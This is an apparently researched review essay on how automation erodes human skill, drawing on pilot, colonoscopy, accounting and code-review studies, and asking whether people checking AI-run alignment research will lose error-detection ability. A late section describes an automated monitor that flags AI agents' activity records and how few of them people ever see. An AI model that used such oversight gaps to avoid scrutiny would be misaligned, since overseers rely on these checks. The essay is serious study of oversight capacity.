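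Flying by hand in quiet conditions helps with steering more than with cognitive skills, because it gives a pilot little practice at working out the aircraft's position or resolving conflicting instruments. Casner and colleagues think that following the flight director by hand probably isn't enough even to maintain instrument scanning. Ebbatson found that pilots differed in skill mostly during the demanding parts of the flight. But asking pilots to turn off the automation when they are busy would carry its own risks, and he thinks regulators have to weigh those against the benefit of practice.

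In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. If so, the agency would have had difficulty telling whether airlines had followed its advice. In a later alert, SAFO 17007, the FAA asked for changes to airlines' operating policies, ground training, flight training and proficiency checks, and listed Casner's study as related guidance.

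The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-123, from 2022, has a broader subject, flightpath management, which it defines as planning, carrying out and assuring the guidance and control of an aircraft's path and energy. This includes monitoring the automation as well as flying by hand, so it is closer to the skills that Casner's pilots found hardest. The FAA paid for the study by Lubold and colleagues to find out which of these skills fade.

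There is little evidence that these measures have worked. None of the studies above compared pilots' skills before and after a rule change, and a fall in accidents wouldn't show that the measures worked, because aircraft and their automation have also improved. Lubold and colleagues recommend regular practice, and the pilots in their study who had been away recalled more as the session went on. This shows that practice can refresh a pilot's memory, but it doesn't show whether airlines provide enough practice.

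One result in Casner's study suggests that what pilots practise matters. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They handled the three failures no better than the others, perhaps because the training repeats a few familiar faults and pilots learn to recognise only those.

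## How fast detection skill fades and how practice restores it

The pilot studies give no rate of loss, but psychologists have measured rates for many other skills by training people, stopping their practice and testing them again later. On average, people lost half of what they had gained within about six months to a year. Most had only recently learned the task and then stopped doing it entirely, so these figures probably overstate the loss for a veteran who still works without AI on some days. The Polish result is consistent with a half-life (the time in which detection falls by half) of anywhere from about two months to three years, and also with a single drop and no further decline.

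### Skills that people stop using

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 178 results from about 50 articles on people who had stopped practising a skill in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998). They measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Someone of average skill who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of the group's earlier scores.

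Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same years, but only for skills involving bodily movement. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

| Time without practice | All skills (1998 analysis) | Accuracy on movement tasks (2023 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
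| Under 1 day | None (3) | Included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The rows in each column differ partly because researchers used different tasks for different gaps, so neither column is a forgetting curve. In the 1998 figures, people lost more in a week than in one to three months, which can't be true of any one skill. Tatel suspects that the large early losses came from tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which he left out.

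The main result of the 1998 article, given in its abstract, is a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. This means that 92% of the group's earlier scores were higher than the average participant's later score. The discussion also misstates this result, saying that the average participant performed at less than 92% of their earlier level. The 1.4 figure doesn't show what percentage of the skill remains.

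Arthur and colleagues found that performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75 standard deviations), and that accuracy declined about three times as much as speed (1.00 against 0.32). Finding an adenoma is mostly a cognitive task in which accuracy matters more than speed, so these figures suggest the skill should fade fairly fast. But they did not analyse perceptual skills separately, and suggested that later researchers check whether such skills fade at a different rate.

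The largest analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for measures that combined the two.

Tatel estimated in his dissertation that people kept about 68% of their gain in accuracy after three months without practice, 52% after six months and 20% after a year. These figures assume a straight-line decline. Curves fitted the accuracy data better, but he rejected them because they implied that skill sometimes improves as disuse gets longer. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in results for accuracy, so the type of task and the way researchers tested it probably matter a great deal.

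Tatel left out visual search because it involves too little movement. His figures therefore apply better to steering the scope than to noticing a flat adenoma on the screen. He found that accuracy fell more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and that people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones. Colonoscopy is a complex real-world task, which suggests that skill at it fades more slowly than his averages indicate.

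The European aviation regulator's rule is that people retain skill at continuous tasks better than skill at procedures with separate steps. Tatel found this pattern for measures that combined speed and accuracy, but no difference for accuracy alone. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, supports the rule. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, though they thought this might be because many of their continuous tasks were cognitive.

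### Practising beyond mastery and relearning

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching a set standard, such as one attempt without errors. If a soldier needs ten attempts to reach that standard and then makes five more, the overlearning is 50%. The extra practice may make the skill more automatic, so it takes less concentration. Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important influence on how well people retain a skill. Arthur and colleagues found only a small effect, but just 30 of their 178 results included the amount of overlearning, and those amounts were similar.

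The Polish doctors had far more practice than these experiments cover. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, while participants in a typical study might get a few extra attempts. The doctors' skill should therefore fade much more slowly than the averages suggest. By contrast, Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they first qualified. They had learned the skill recently and probably hadn't used it much since.

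A faded skill also takes less time to relearn than it took to learn. In one of the earliest studies, published in 1906, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another researcher tested his own typing after breaks of 25 and 50 years, the second time when he was over 80. People in these early experiments usually restarted below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it. The samples were tiny, often just the researcher, but few later studies have covered such long gaps.

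Quick relearning makes skill loss hard to measure. Suppose a golfer returns after a year, misses the first putt badly and then makes the next nine. The average score looks fine, although the first putt shows a real loss. In his dissertation, Tatel used the first attempt wherever a study reported it, but many studies gave only an average. In 378 of the 1,352 results, people did better after the break than before it. Most of these breaks lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer.

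Some of those people may have relearned during the test, practised during the break or worked more slowly to make fewer errors. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) shows experimentally that different ways of measuring and analysing the same skill lead to biased conclusions, especially when people are relearning. It concludes that we still don't know definitively how much skill people retain after disuse.

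Relearning may also be slower in colonoscopy than in typing, because a typist can see a wrong letter on the page, while a doctor who misses an adenoma sees what looks like healthy lining. Returning to unaided work might not restore detection quickly unless someone tells doctors what they missed.

### What two points say about a curve

The Polish study gives two detection rates, 28.4% before the doctors had AI and 22.4% afterwards with the AI off. To turn them into a speed, one has to assume a shape for the decline. With exponential decay, in which the rate falls by the same proportion every month, the half-life is

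half-life = time × ln 2 / ln(rate before / rate after).

If the decline took three months, the half-life would be 3 × 0.693 / ln(28.4 / 22.4), or about nine months. The study's confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points, which would mean a half-life of 4.5 months, to a fall of 1.6 points, which would mean three years.

Three months is too long an estimate of average exposure, though, because the 22.4% is an average over the whole later period, which included patients who came shortly after the software arrived and others who came almost three months after. If the average exposure was six weeks, the half-life estimates fall by half, to about 4.5 months, with a range from a little over two months to a year and a half. The true average was probably somewhat longer than six weeks, since the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic.

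Other curves fit the same two rates equally well. The table shows what each curve predicts for later unaided examinations of the usual patients, assuming a rate of 22.4% at three months.

| What happened | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 17.7% | 11.0% | 1.6% |
| Straight-line decline | 16.4% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Decline that levels off at 20% | 20.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
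| One-time drop | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| No loss, but winter patients had fewer adenomas | 28.4% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

Exponential decay and a straight-line decline are both unrealistic over long periods because they would take the detection rate to near zero or below. Even a careless endoscopist will notice a large adenoma in the middle of the screen, so any real loss must level off, but two detection rates aren't enough to determine where.

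The Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is a better guide to the long run. The doctors used CADe in half of their rooms for three years, and their unaided detection did not decline. A half-life of nine months would have reduced it by about 94%, and even a half-life of three years would have cut it in half. The study has weaknesses, including the possibility that patients in the rooms without AI were sicker, but they are too small to hide a loss of that size. If the Polish doctors did get worse, a drop that soon levelled off is much more likely than a continuing decline.

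A levelling-off also fits a habit of relying on the software better than it fits forgetting, because forgetting should continue for as long as the skill goes unused.

The dates of the Polish examinations could help distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop, but there were probably too few examinations. If the 648 later ones were split into an early and a late half, exponential decay would make the detection rate four or five points lower in the late half, while a sudden drop would make the two halves equal. The margin of error on that difference would be about six points either way. Following the same doctors for longer would distinguish the two patterns more clearly, because the predicted rates differ by about five points after six months and 11 after a year.

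The loss may also depend on how often doctors use the software rather than on how many months pass. If so, the Polish figures imply that a doctor's detection rate would halve after roughly 145 AI-assisted colonoscopies, assuming each doctor had done about 50. The Norwegian experts each did about 180, and their detection rate after the software was removed was close to what it had been before they used it, so a lasting loss at that pace seems unlikely.

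### A forgetting rate fitted to the Polish result

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give a more exact figure. They developed a mathematical model of what happens to people's skill when they hand work to AI, and from the Polish result they calculated a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. In their main equation, H is a person's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that the person delegates:

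dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which depends on how much work the person still does (1 − D) and how skilled they already are, and α sets its speed. The small constant ε lets someone with no skill start to learn. The second part is forgetting, which increases with delegation, and β sets its speed. Park and colleagues estimated β for four fields.

| Field | Fall in skill they assumed | Period | Fitted forgetting rate |
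|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopists using CADe | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Drivers using satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots using autopilot | 38% | about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

All four rates follow from simple exponential decay if people delegate everything (D = 1). The endoscopists' rate of 0.02 per week was derived from a 21% fall in skill, so applying it over 12 weeks gives the same fall, leaving e^(−0.24), or 79%, of the original skill. The rate therefore repeats the half-life calculation, with 12 weeks instead of three months, and gives a half-life of about eight months.

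The Polish doctors used AI in only about 53% of their diagnostic examinations in the later period. Putting D = 0.53 into the equation with the same forgetting rate gives a fall of about 12%, to a detection rate of 25%, and including the learning part would make the fall smaller still. To reproduce the Polish result, the forgetting rate would have to be almost twice as high. Even 53% overstates how much the doctors delegated, since they still steered the scope and searched the screen when the AI was on.

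Park and colleagues report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25 between fields, and attribute this to real differences in how firmly people learn different skills. But they got this factor by comparing a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same units, the endoscopists' rate is about 43 times the pilots'. If the students had one session a week, their rate would be about 100 times the pilots'.

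Park and colleagues' four inputs measure different things. The students who used GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students in an exam, but they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. The 30% for drivers is an estimate that Park and colleagues consider consistent with a correlation between using satellite navigation and worse spatial memory. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on some tasks as a 38% loss of skill. If every pilot had become slightly worse and 38% had dropped just below the pass mark, the average loss would be much smaller.

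The equation can reproduce each of these falls, but that doesn't show it is right, because a model with one adjustable number can match any single fall. Park and colleagues concede that an estimate from a single time point has "zero degrees of freedom", meaning that no data are left to test it. They argue that the equation's success in four fields is evidence for it, but they set the rate separately in each field, so it was almost certain to fit.

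They also tested the model on 102 average maths scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international school test, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. The model fitted well, and a good fit wasn't guaranteed because there were many more data points than adjustable parameters. But school systems changed in many other ways over those two decades, and a link between internet use and national maths scores is poor evidence about how fast an endoscopist's skill fades.

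The model predicts that people who lose nearly all of a skill will hardly ever recover it, even if the AI is taken away, because its equation assumes that people with little skill learn slowly. The equation also assumes that a lapsed expert learns at the same rate as a beginner with the same level of skill. In the typing experiments, however, people relearned an old skill faster than they had first learned it. The model therefore probably exaggerates how permanent the loss would be, at least for former experts.

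The choice of equation also matters in other fields. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), found that a training model's results depend greatly on how it represents learning and forgetting.

In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) assume that people maintain skill through effort and that AI help reduces effort. They then use theory to work out when more help would lower productivity in the long run. They show that this can happen, but whether it does for endoscopists depends on how much their effort falls and how much skill they lose as a result.

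### How much practice keeps a skill

Occasional practice may prevent most of the loss in accuracy. In Tatel's data, people who had some chance to perform a skill during the break lost accuracy more slowly than people who had none, by 0.06 standard deviations per month. The average loss was 0.08 per month. The confidence interval for the difference is wide (0.02 to 0.11), and the practice ranged from an earlier test to a work placement, so the result doesn't show how many hours are enough. Tatel found no clear benefit for speed.

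This is another reason to doubt that disuse explains the Polish result. If a few chances to practise can preserve most of a newly learned skill, an average of about 34 unaided colonoscopies per doctor in the later period should have been enough to maintain the skill of people with decades of experience.

Regular work without AI is the obvious way to apply this to endoscopy. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than their baseline. But they assumed in their equation that practice builds skill and delegation erodes it, so the simulation was bound to favour practice.

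The Polish doctors already did far more than 20% of their examinations without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. Either days without AI did not protect them or something other than the software caused the fall. The Japanese doctors had a similar arrangement and showed no decline. Neither study compared doctors with many and few days without AI, so neither shows how much such days help. A trial could measure this by assigning some doctors to use AI in every examination and others to work without it one day a week, then testing everyone with the AI off.

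The type of practice may matter more than the amount. If doctors have got used to waiting for the software's green box, a day without it lets them practise searching actively, but they don't find out whether they are searching well. Sinonquel and colleagues' blinded study, in which only a second observer saw the software's output, suggests a way to provide that feedback. In ordinary practice, the second observer could speak up once the doctor had passed a marked lesion. The doctor would search unaided but still learn of the miss, and the patient would still benefit from the software.

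Practice should also resemble the work it prepares people for. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.94 standard deviations when people were tested under the same conditions as in training, and 2.07 when the conditions differed. Only four results came from tests under different conditions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. But the gap suggests that searching with the software on is imperfect practice for searching with it off.

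In randomised trials, CADe increased the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas by about eight percentage points. Based on that gain, doctors who did a fifth of their examinations without CADe would find adenomas in one or two fewer patients per 100 overall. The reduction would be smaller if this practice also improved their searching when they used AI.

Recorded colonoscopies avoid this drawback. Doctors could search videos that contain known adenomas and see immediately which adenomas they had missed. This would also measure their sensitivity. But the videos would only train doctors to recognise adenomas, because whoever recorded them has already chosen which parts of the lining to show. A doctor who has become careless about exposing the lining would need to practise with a scope.

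## Whether the findings apply to people checking AI-run research

People who check AI-run research give up more hands-on practice than endoscopists who use CADe, but they also have more ways to catch an error. In AI-run research, an AI agent writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper, and a person decides whether to believe the result. No published study appears to have measured whether people in this role get worse at finding errors unaided. The nearest evidence, from accountants, programmers and online volunteers, suggests that effort can drop within minutes and that skill can disappear over a decade, but it doesn't show experts losing skill within months.

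### Why they might apply

Some AI tools list possible flaws in a paper or code. A reviewer using one still has to notice the flaws it leaves out, such as a missing control group or test questions that leaked into a model's training data. Similarly, Taib and colleagues tested mammogram readers who had to find cancers that the AI had missed. Those readers had the AI on during the test, but a reviewer who gets used to working from a list might also search less carefully without one.

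Reviewers also stand to lose more practice than endoscopists do. A researcher who hands experiments to an AI agent no longer writes the code, tracks down the bugs or sees results come out wrong, and people learn what a faulty experiment looks like by doing that work. Bainbridge's plant operators were in much the same position. Weak evidence from the pilot studies also suggests that cognitive skills like these fade sooner than the skill of steering a plane.

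### Why they might not

A reviewer can reread the paper, rerun the code and work out from first principles whether the conclusion follows, whereas an endoscopist has a few minutes to inspect a moving image and may not get a second look at a missed adenoma. If each of a reviewer's checks catches 60% of flaws, two independent checks together catch 84%. If her skill drops by a fifth, about as much as detection fell in Poland, each check catches 48% and the two together catch 73%, a relative fall of 13% compared with 20% for a single check.

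This protects her if she loses skill, but not if she puts in less effort. If she keeps all her skill but skips the second check, the share of flaws she catches drops from 84% to 60%. Her two checks also won't be fully independent, because if she doesn't know about a kind of flaw, she will miss it both times.

Reviewers often don't use the extra checks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

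Another objection is that reviewing is itself practice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' published opinions, proposes that reviewing skill grows with practice and that AI help can increase it. But it also proposes that shallow reviews reduce the skill, because reviewers who skim code understand less of it the next time.

Programmers may be getting more of this practice than before. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which accepted code changes rose 98% while review time rose 91%. If that means more hours spent reviewing, and not just longer waits, the comparison with the Polish doctors does not hold, because AI reduced the doctors' unaided practice. But more reviewing will help only if people do it carefully and find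 out what they missed.

### Accountants who lost their software

The clearest case of office workers losing a skill comes from an accounting firm that had automated part of its work with conventional software. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the accountants had used the software for more than a decade and that, when the firm stopped using it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Aalto University, where two of the researchers work, makes the stronger claim that staff could no longer perform core accounting tasks.

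*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) traces the loss to complacency among the accountants and in the firm as a whole. As people relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and assessed its output less carefully. The researchers warn that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss.

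This case is close to what people fear will happen in research. The software did the task, the humans were supposed to understand and check the result, and their loss of skill became apparent only once the software was gone. But it is a single case, with no measurement of the accountants' skill beforehand, and they struggled to do a task themselves, which is different from failing to find errors in someone else's work. Their skills had also gone unused for a decade, so the case is weak evidence about what happens in three months. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard.

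### Effort after fifteen minutes of AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster effects in three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants could ask an AI assistant for help with a series of problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

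| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no earlier AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers first screened everyone with an unaided test, and the gap was six points instead of 17.

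People who had used the AI also skipped problems more often, although in the second experiment this difference could easily be due to chance. Even if they could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. Those who didn't skip may still have tried less hard. The AI users had also missed some practice that the comparison group had just gotten by working through the earlier problems alone.

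Experiments by Liu and colleagues bear on whether reduced effort carries over to work without AI, which the research on endoscopists and radiologists left open. Participants performed worse once they no longer had the AI, even though they had used it for only 10 to 15 minutes.

But the experiments tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day, as it would have to in the Polish clinics. The participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers, whereas an alignment researcher deciding whether an AI system is safe has a much stronger reason. And the participants were solving problems, not looking for errors in finished solutions.

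In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The way they used the AI may not explain this difference, because they chose how to use it. Those who never used it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the comparison group. Having an assistant they ignored can't have made them better at fractions, so these groups probably differed from the start in ways the short screening test didn't pick up.

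### Programmers who review AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the only large study here that follows individual reviewers over time. It covers seven months in 2025, during which 400 programmers made 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The share approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

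Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got into the habit of approving AI code with less scrutiny. They consider it possible but less likely that reviewers learned to trust the code for good reason, because such reviewers would have kept inspecting it just as closely. But the number of comments doesn't measure how closely reviewers inspected the code, because it can also fall when there is less to find, as a count of adenomas can. The companies behind the agents updated them during those months. If the code improved, equally careful reviewers would have approved more of it and commented less. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that better code could explain the rise in approvals.

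Their comparison with human-written code is more informative. In the same projects, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written changes in January and 29.1% in June, while the approval rate for AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Programmers who had lost some of their ability to spot faults should have become more lenient with both. So the figures suggest that reviewers became complacent about AI code, or that the code improved, more than they suggest deskilling. But they are averages over a changing set of reviewers, so they don't show whether individual reviewers became stricter with human colleagues.

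Some code reviewers describe a change that resembles skill reallocation, which is how van de Sande and colleagues interpreted the Polish result. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, programmers said they now concentrate more on a change's purpose and design. Those who could trust an AI reviewer to catch many of the defects worried less about doing so. Reviewers may also have more design to check, since 56% of respondents agreed that programmers now discuss it less before submitting code, while 15% disagreed. A similar shift could improve the checking of research if the worst errors are in experimental design. But these findings are self-reports, and they don't show whether reviewers could still find ordinary defects alone.

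### Judging work that nobody did by hand

A reviewer could keep all her general skill and still know too little about a particular project to judge it. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then gave them a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors.

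The engineers were learning a programming library that was new to them, so the trial provides little evidence about whether experts lose a skill they already have. It is more relevant to how well people understand new work they have handed to AI. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that a professional can be an expert in one area and a learner in another. Someone checking AI-run research will often be a learner, because each project involves unfamiliar code and methods.

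AI use doesn't always reduce learning. Fan also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, though *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, notes that these groups were small. A reviewer who questions an agent about its methods might therefore understand a project better than one who only reads the final paper.

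Kirgis and colleagues had AI-run research checked by people who had done the same research themselves. The team gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering and wrote two papers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's papers on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

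The reviewers objected mostly to the agents' reasoning. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a shift in a model's data, failed, and concluded that nothing inside the model could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewing tools had raised many of the same problems, but they mixed the most damaging ones with many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Hands-on knowledge may be most useful for judging which flaws are fatal.

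The experiment can't confirm this, because no reviewers without such knowledge graded the same papers. Both papers were so poor that less experienced reviewers might have rejected them too. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, as AI agents start more of the research, fewer people will have already worked on the question themselves.

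### What people say about their own skills

Staff at AI companies are among the people most likely to check automated alignment research, and some of them worry about losing the skills to do so. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Their central worry, which Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision", is that they need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may erode those skills. One employee said they "worry much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about their own abilities.

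Others disagreed. One admitted that their skills were fading but said they "could come back if they ever needed to", and another doubted that coding would ever return to what it was before AI. Some deliberately do tasks without Claude to stay sharp. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so many of them were still practising their skills.

These are all self-reports, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's skill. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The engineers' worry is a reasonable prediction by people who know the work, but it isn't evidence that their error detection has declined. Some of the pilots who had been away from flying misjudged their own performance, and engineers could also overestimate or underestimate theirs.

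A survey of students and staff at a German institute has a similar weakness. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, questioned 21, 36 and 23 people in three rounds over six months and reported falling confidence in checking AI answers to difficult problems. The groups were small and overlapped only partly, and there was no comparison group without AI. The researchers did score answers to four maths problems, but the drop from 95.2% correct on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest reflects the difficulty of the problems, not a change over time. They measured people's ability to verify a solution only through self-reports, and they suggest that future studies give people deliberately wrong AI solutions to find, which would be a seeded-error test.

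### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have tested how well machine-learning researchers or code reviewers detect errors without AI, both before they adopted it and afterwards. We therefore have no figure for them comparable to the six-point fall in the Polish study, and it would be wrong to apply that figure to them. Fan explains why existing data can't provide one. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers, but don't show what those workers can do alone. Experiments measure unaided ability, but mostly in students and novices.

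The studies of experts in other fields don't make up for this. Margondai and colleagues describe the field evidence that people become less capable of working without AI as one contested study, a template from aviation and a set of small or correlational findings. They also cite a large body of research on earlier technologies that gives reason to expect the opposite.

Testing experts without AI is also becoming harder. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to repeat an earlier experiment on whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. It randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

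When METR tried to repeat the experiment, 57 developers took part and completed more than 800 tasks. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* therefore overstates the problem when it reports that METR couldn't repeat the experiment because developers refused to participate. METR attributes developers' reluctance mainly to their expecting AI to save them more time, and partly to its pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour. METR measured how long tasks took, not how many errors people found, and reluctance to work without AI doesn't necessarily mean that developers have lost the ability to do so.

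The same reluctance could distort a study of error detection. If the people who depend most on AI refuse to be tested without it, the remaining volunteers will probably have lost the least skill, and the study will underestimate the average loss. A before-and-after study also needs experts who have not yet started using AI, and in software and machine learning there are fewer of them every month.

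## What the rate of decline implies for the timetable of automated alignment research

OpenAI wants to have an AI system by March 2028 that can advance AI research, including alignment research. If reviewers lose a fifth of their unaided ability to detect errors within three months of handing work to AI, that loss will come well before the target date, but if it takes five years, they will still have most of their skill in March 2028. Nobody has measured which rate is closer for researchers, and a laboratory would need to prepare differently for each.

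### How fast AI is taking over the work

Anthropic has published ratings of AI's role in its own research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its Claude model as leading (AL4) less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that AL4 means AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. AI did at least large parts of the task under close human direction in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was at AL5.

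The February and August figures are only two points, so they don't establish a trend. A straight line through them would reach 100% in early 2028, about when OpenAI expects to have its automated researcher, but the rise could slow because people are probably still leading the tasks that are hardest to hand over. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to make these ratings and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries a risk.

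The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude leads. Computing use is a rough indicator. In one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. This suggests that safety work is not behind other AI research in automation, although some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

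Newer figures also show rapid change. According to Anthropic's amended share-offering filing, as reported in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work. In November, METR published an 11-week investigation of the company. The investigation's main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

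METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. It found that human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

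Code review by people had already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company also has an automated monitor that reads records of its AI agents' activity and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every 1,000. It passes about 50 of those to people, so they see roughly one record in every one or two million. The monitor looks for dangerous behaviour rather than mistaken conclusions, but at this volume people could read only a tiny fraction of the agents' work themselves.

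### Three speeds of loss

OpenAI's target is 16 months after METR's November report. The table follows a hypothetical reviewer who catches 80% of serious errors when she starts handing work to AI. In the two fast cases, her detection rate falls by 21%, the same relative drop as in the Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate. In the slow case, it falls by 21% every five years. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates for real researchers.

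| What happens to her | Caught after 3 months | Caught after 16 months | After a warning and a few days without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loses ability within months, then levels off | 63% | 63% | Still about 63% |
| She loses ability over years | 79% | 75% | Still about 75% |
| She pays less attention | 63% | 63% | About 80% |

If reviewers lose ability within months, moving an important check from early 2028 to mid-2027 would gain nothing, because their skill would already have declined by then. The laboratory would have to do the check before the handover, keep some reviewers out of the handover, or retrain people with feedback on what they missed. Evidence from other fields makes such a fast loss unlikely for experienced reviewers, though researchers may give up more practice than endoscopists did.

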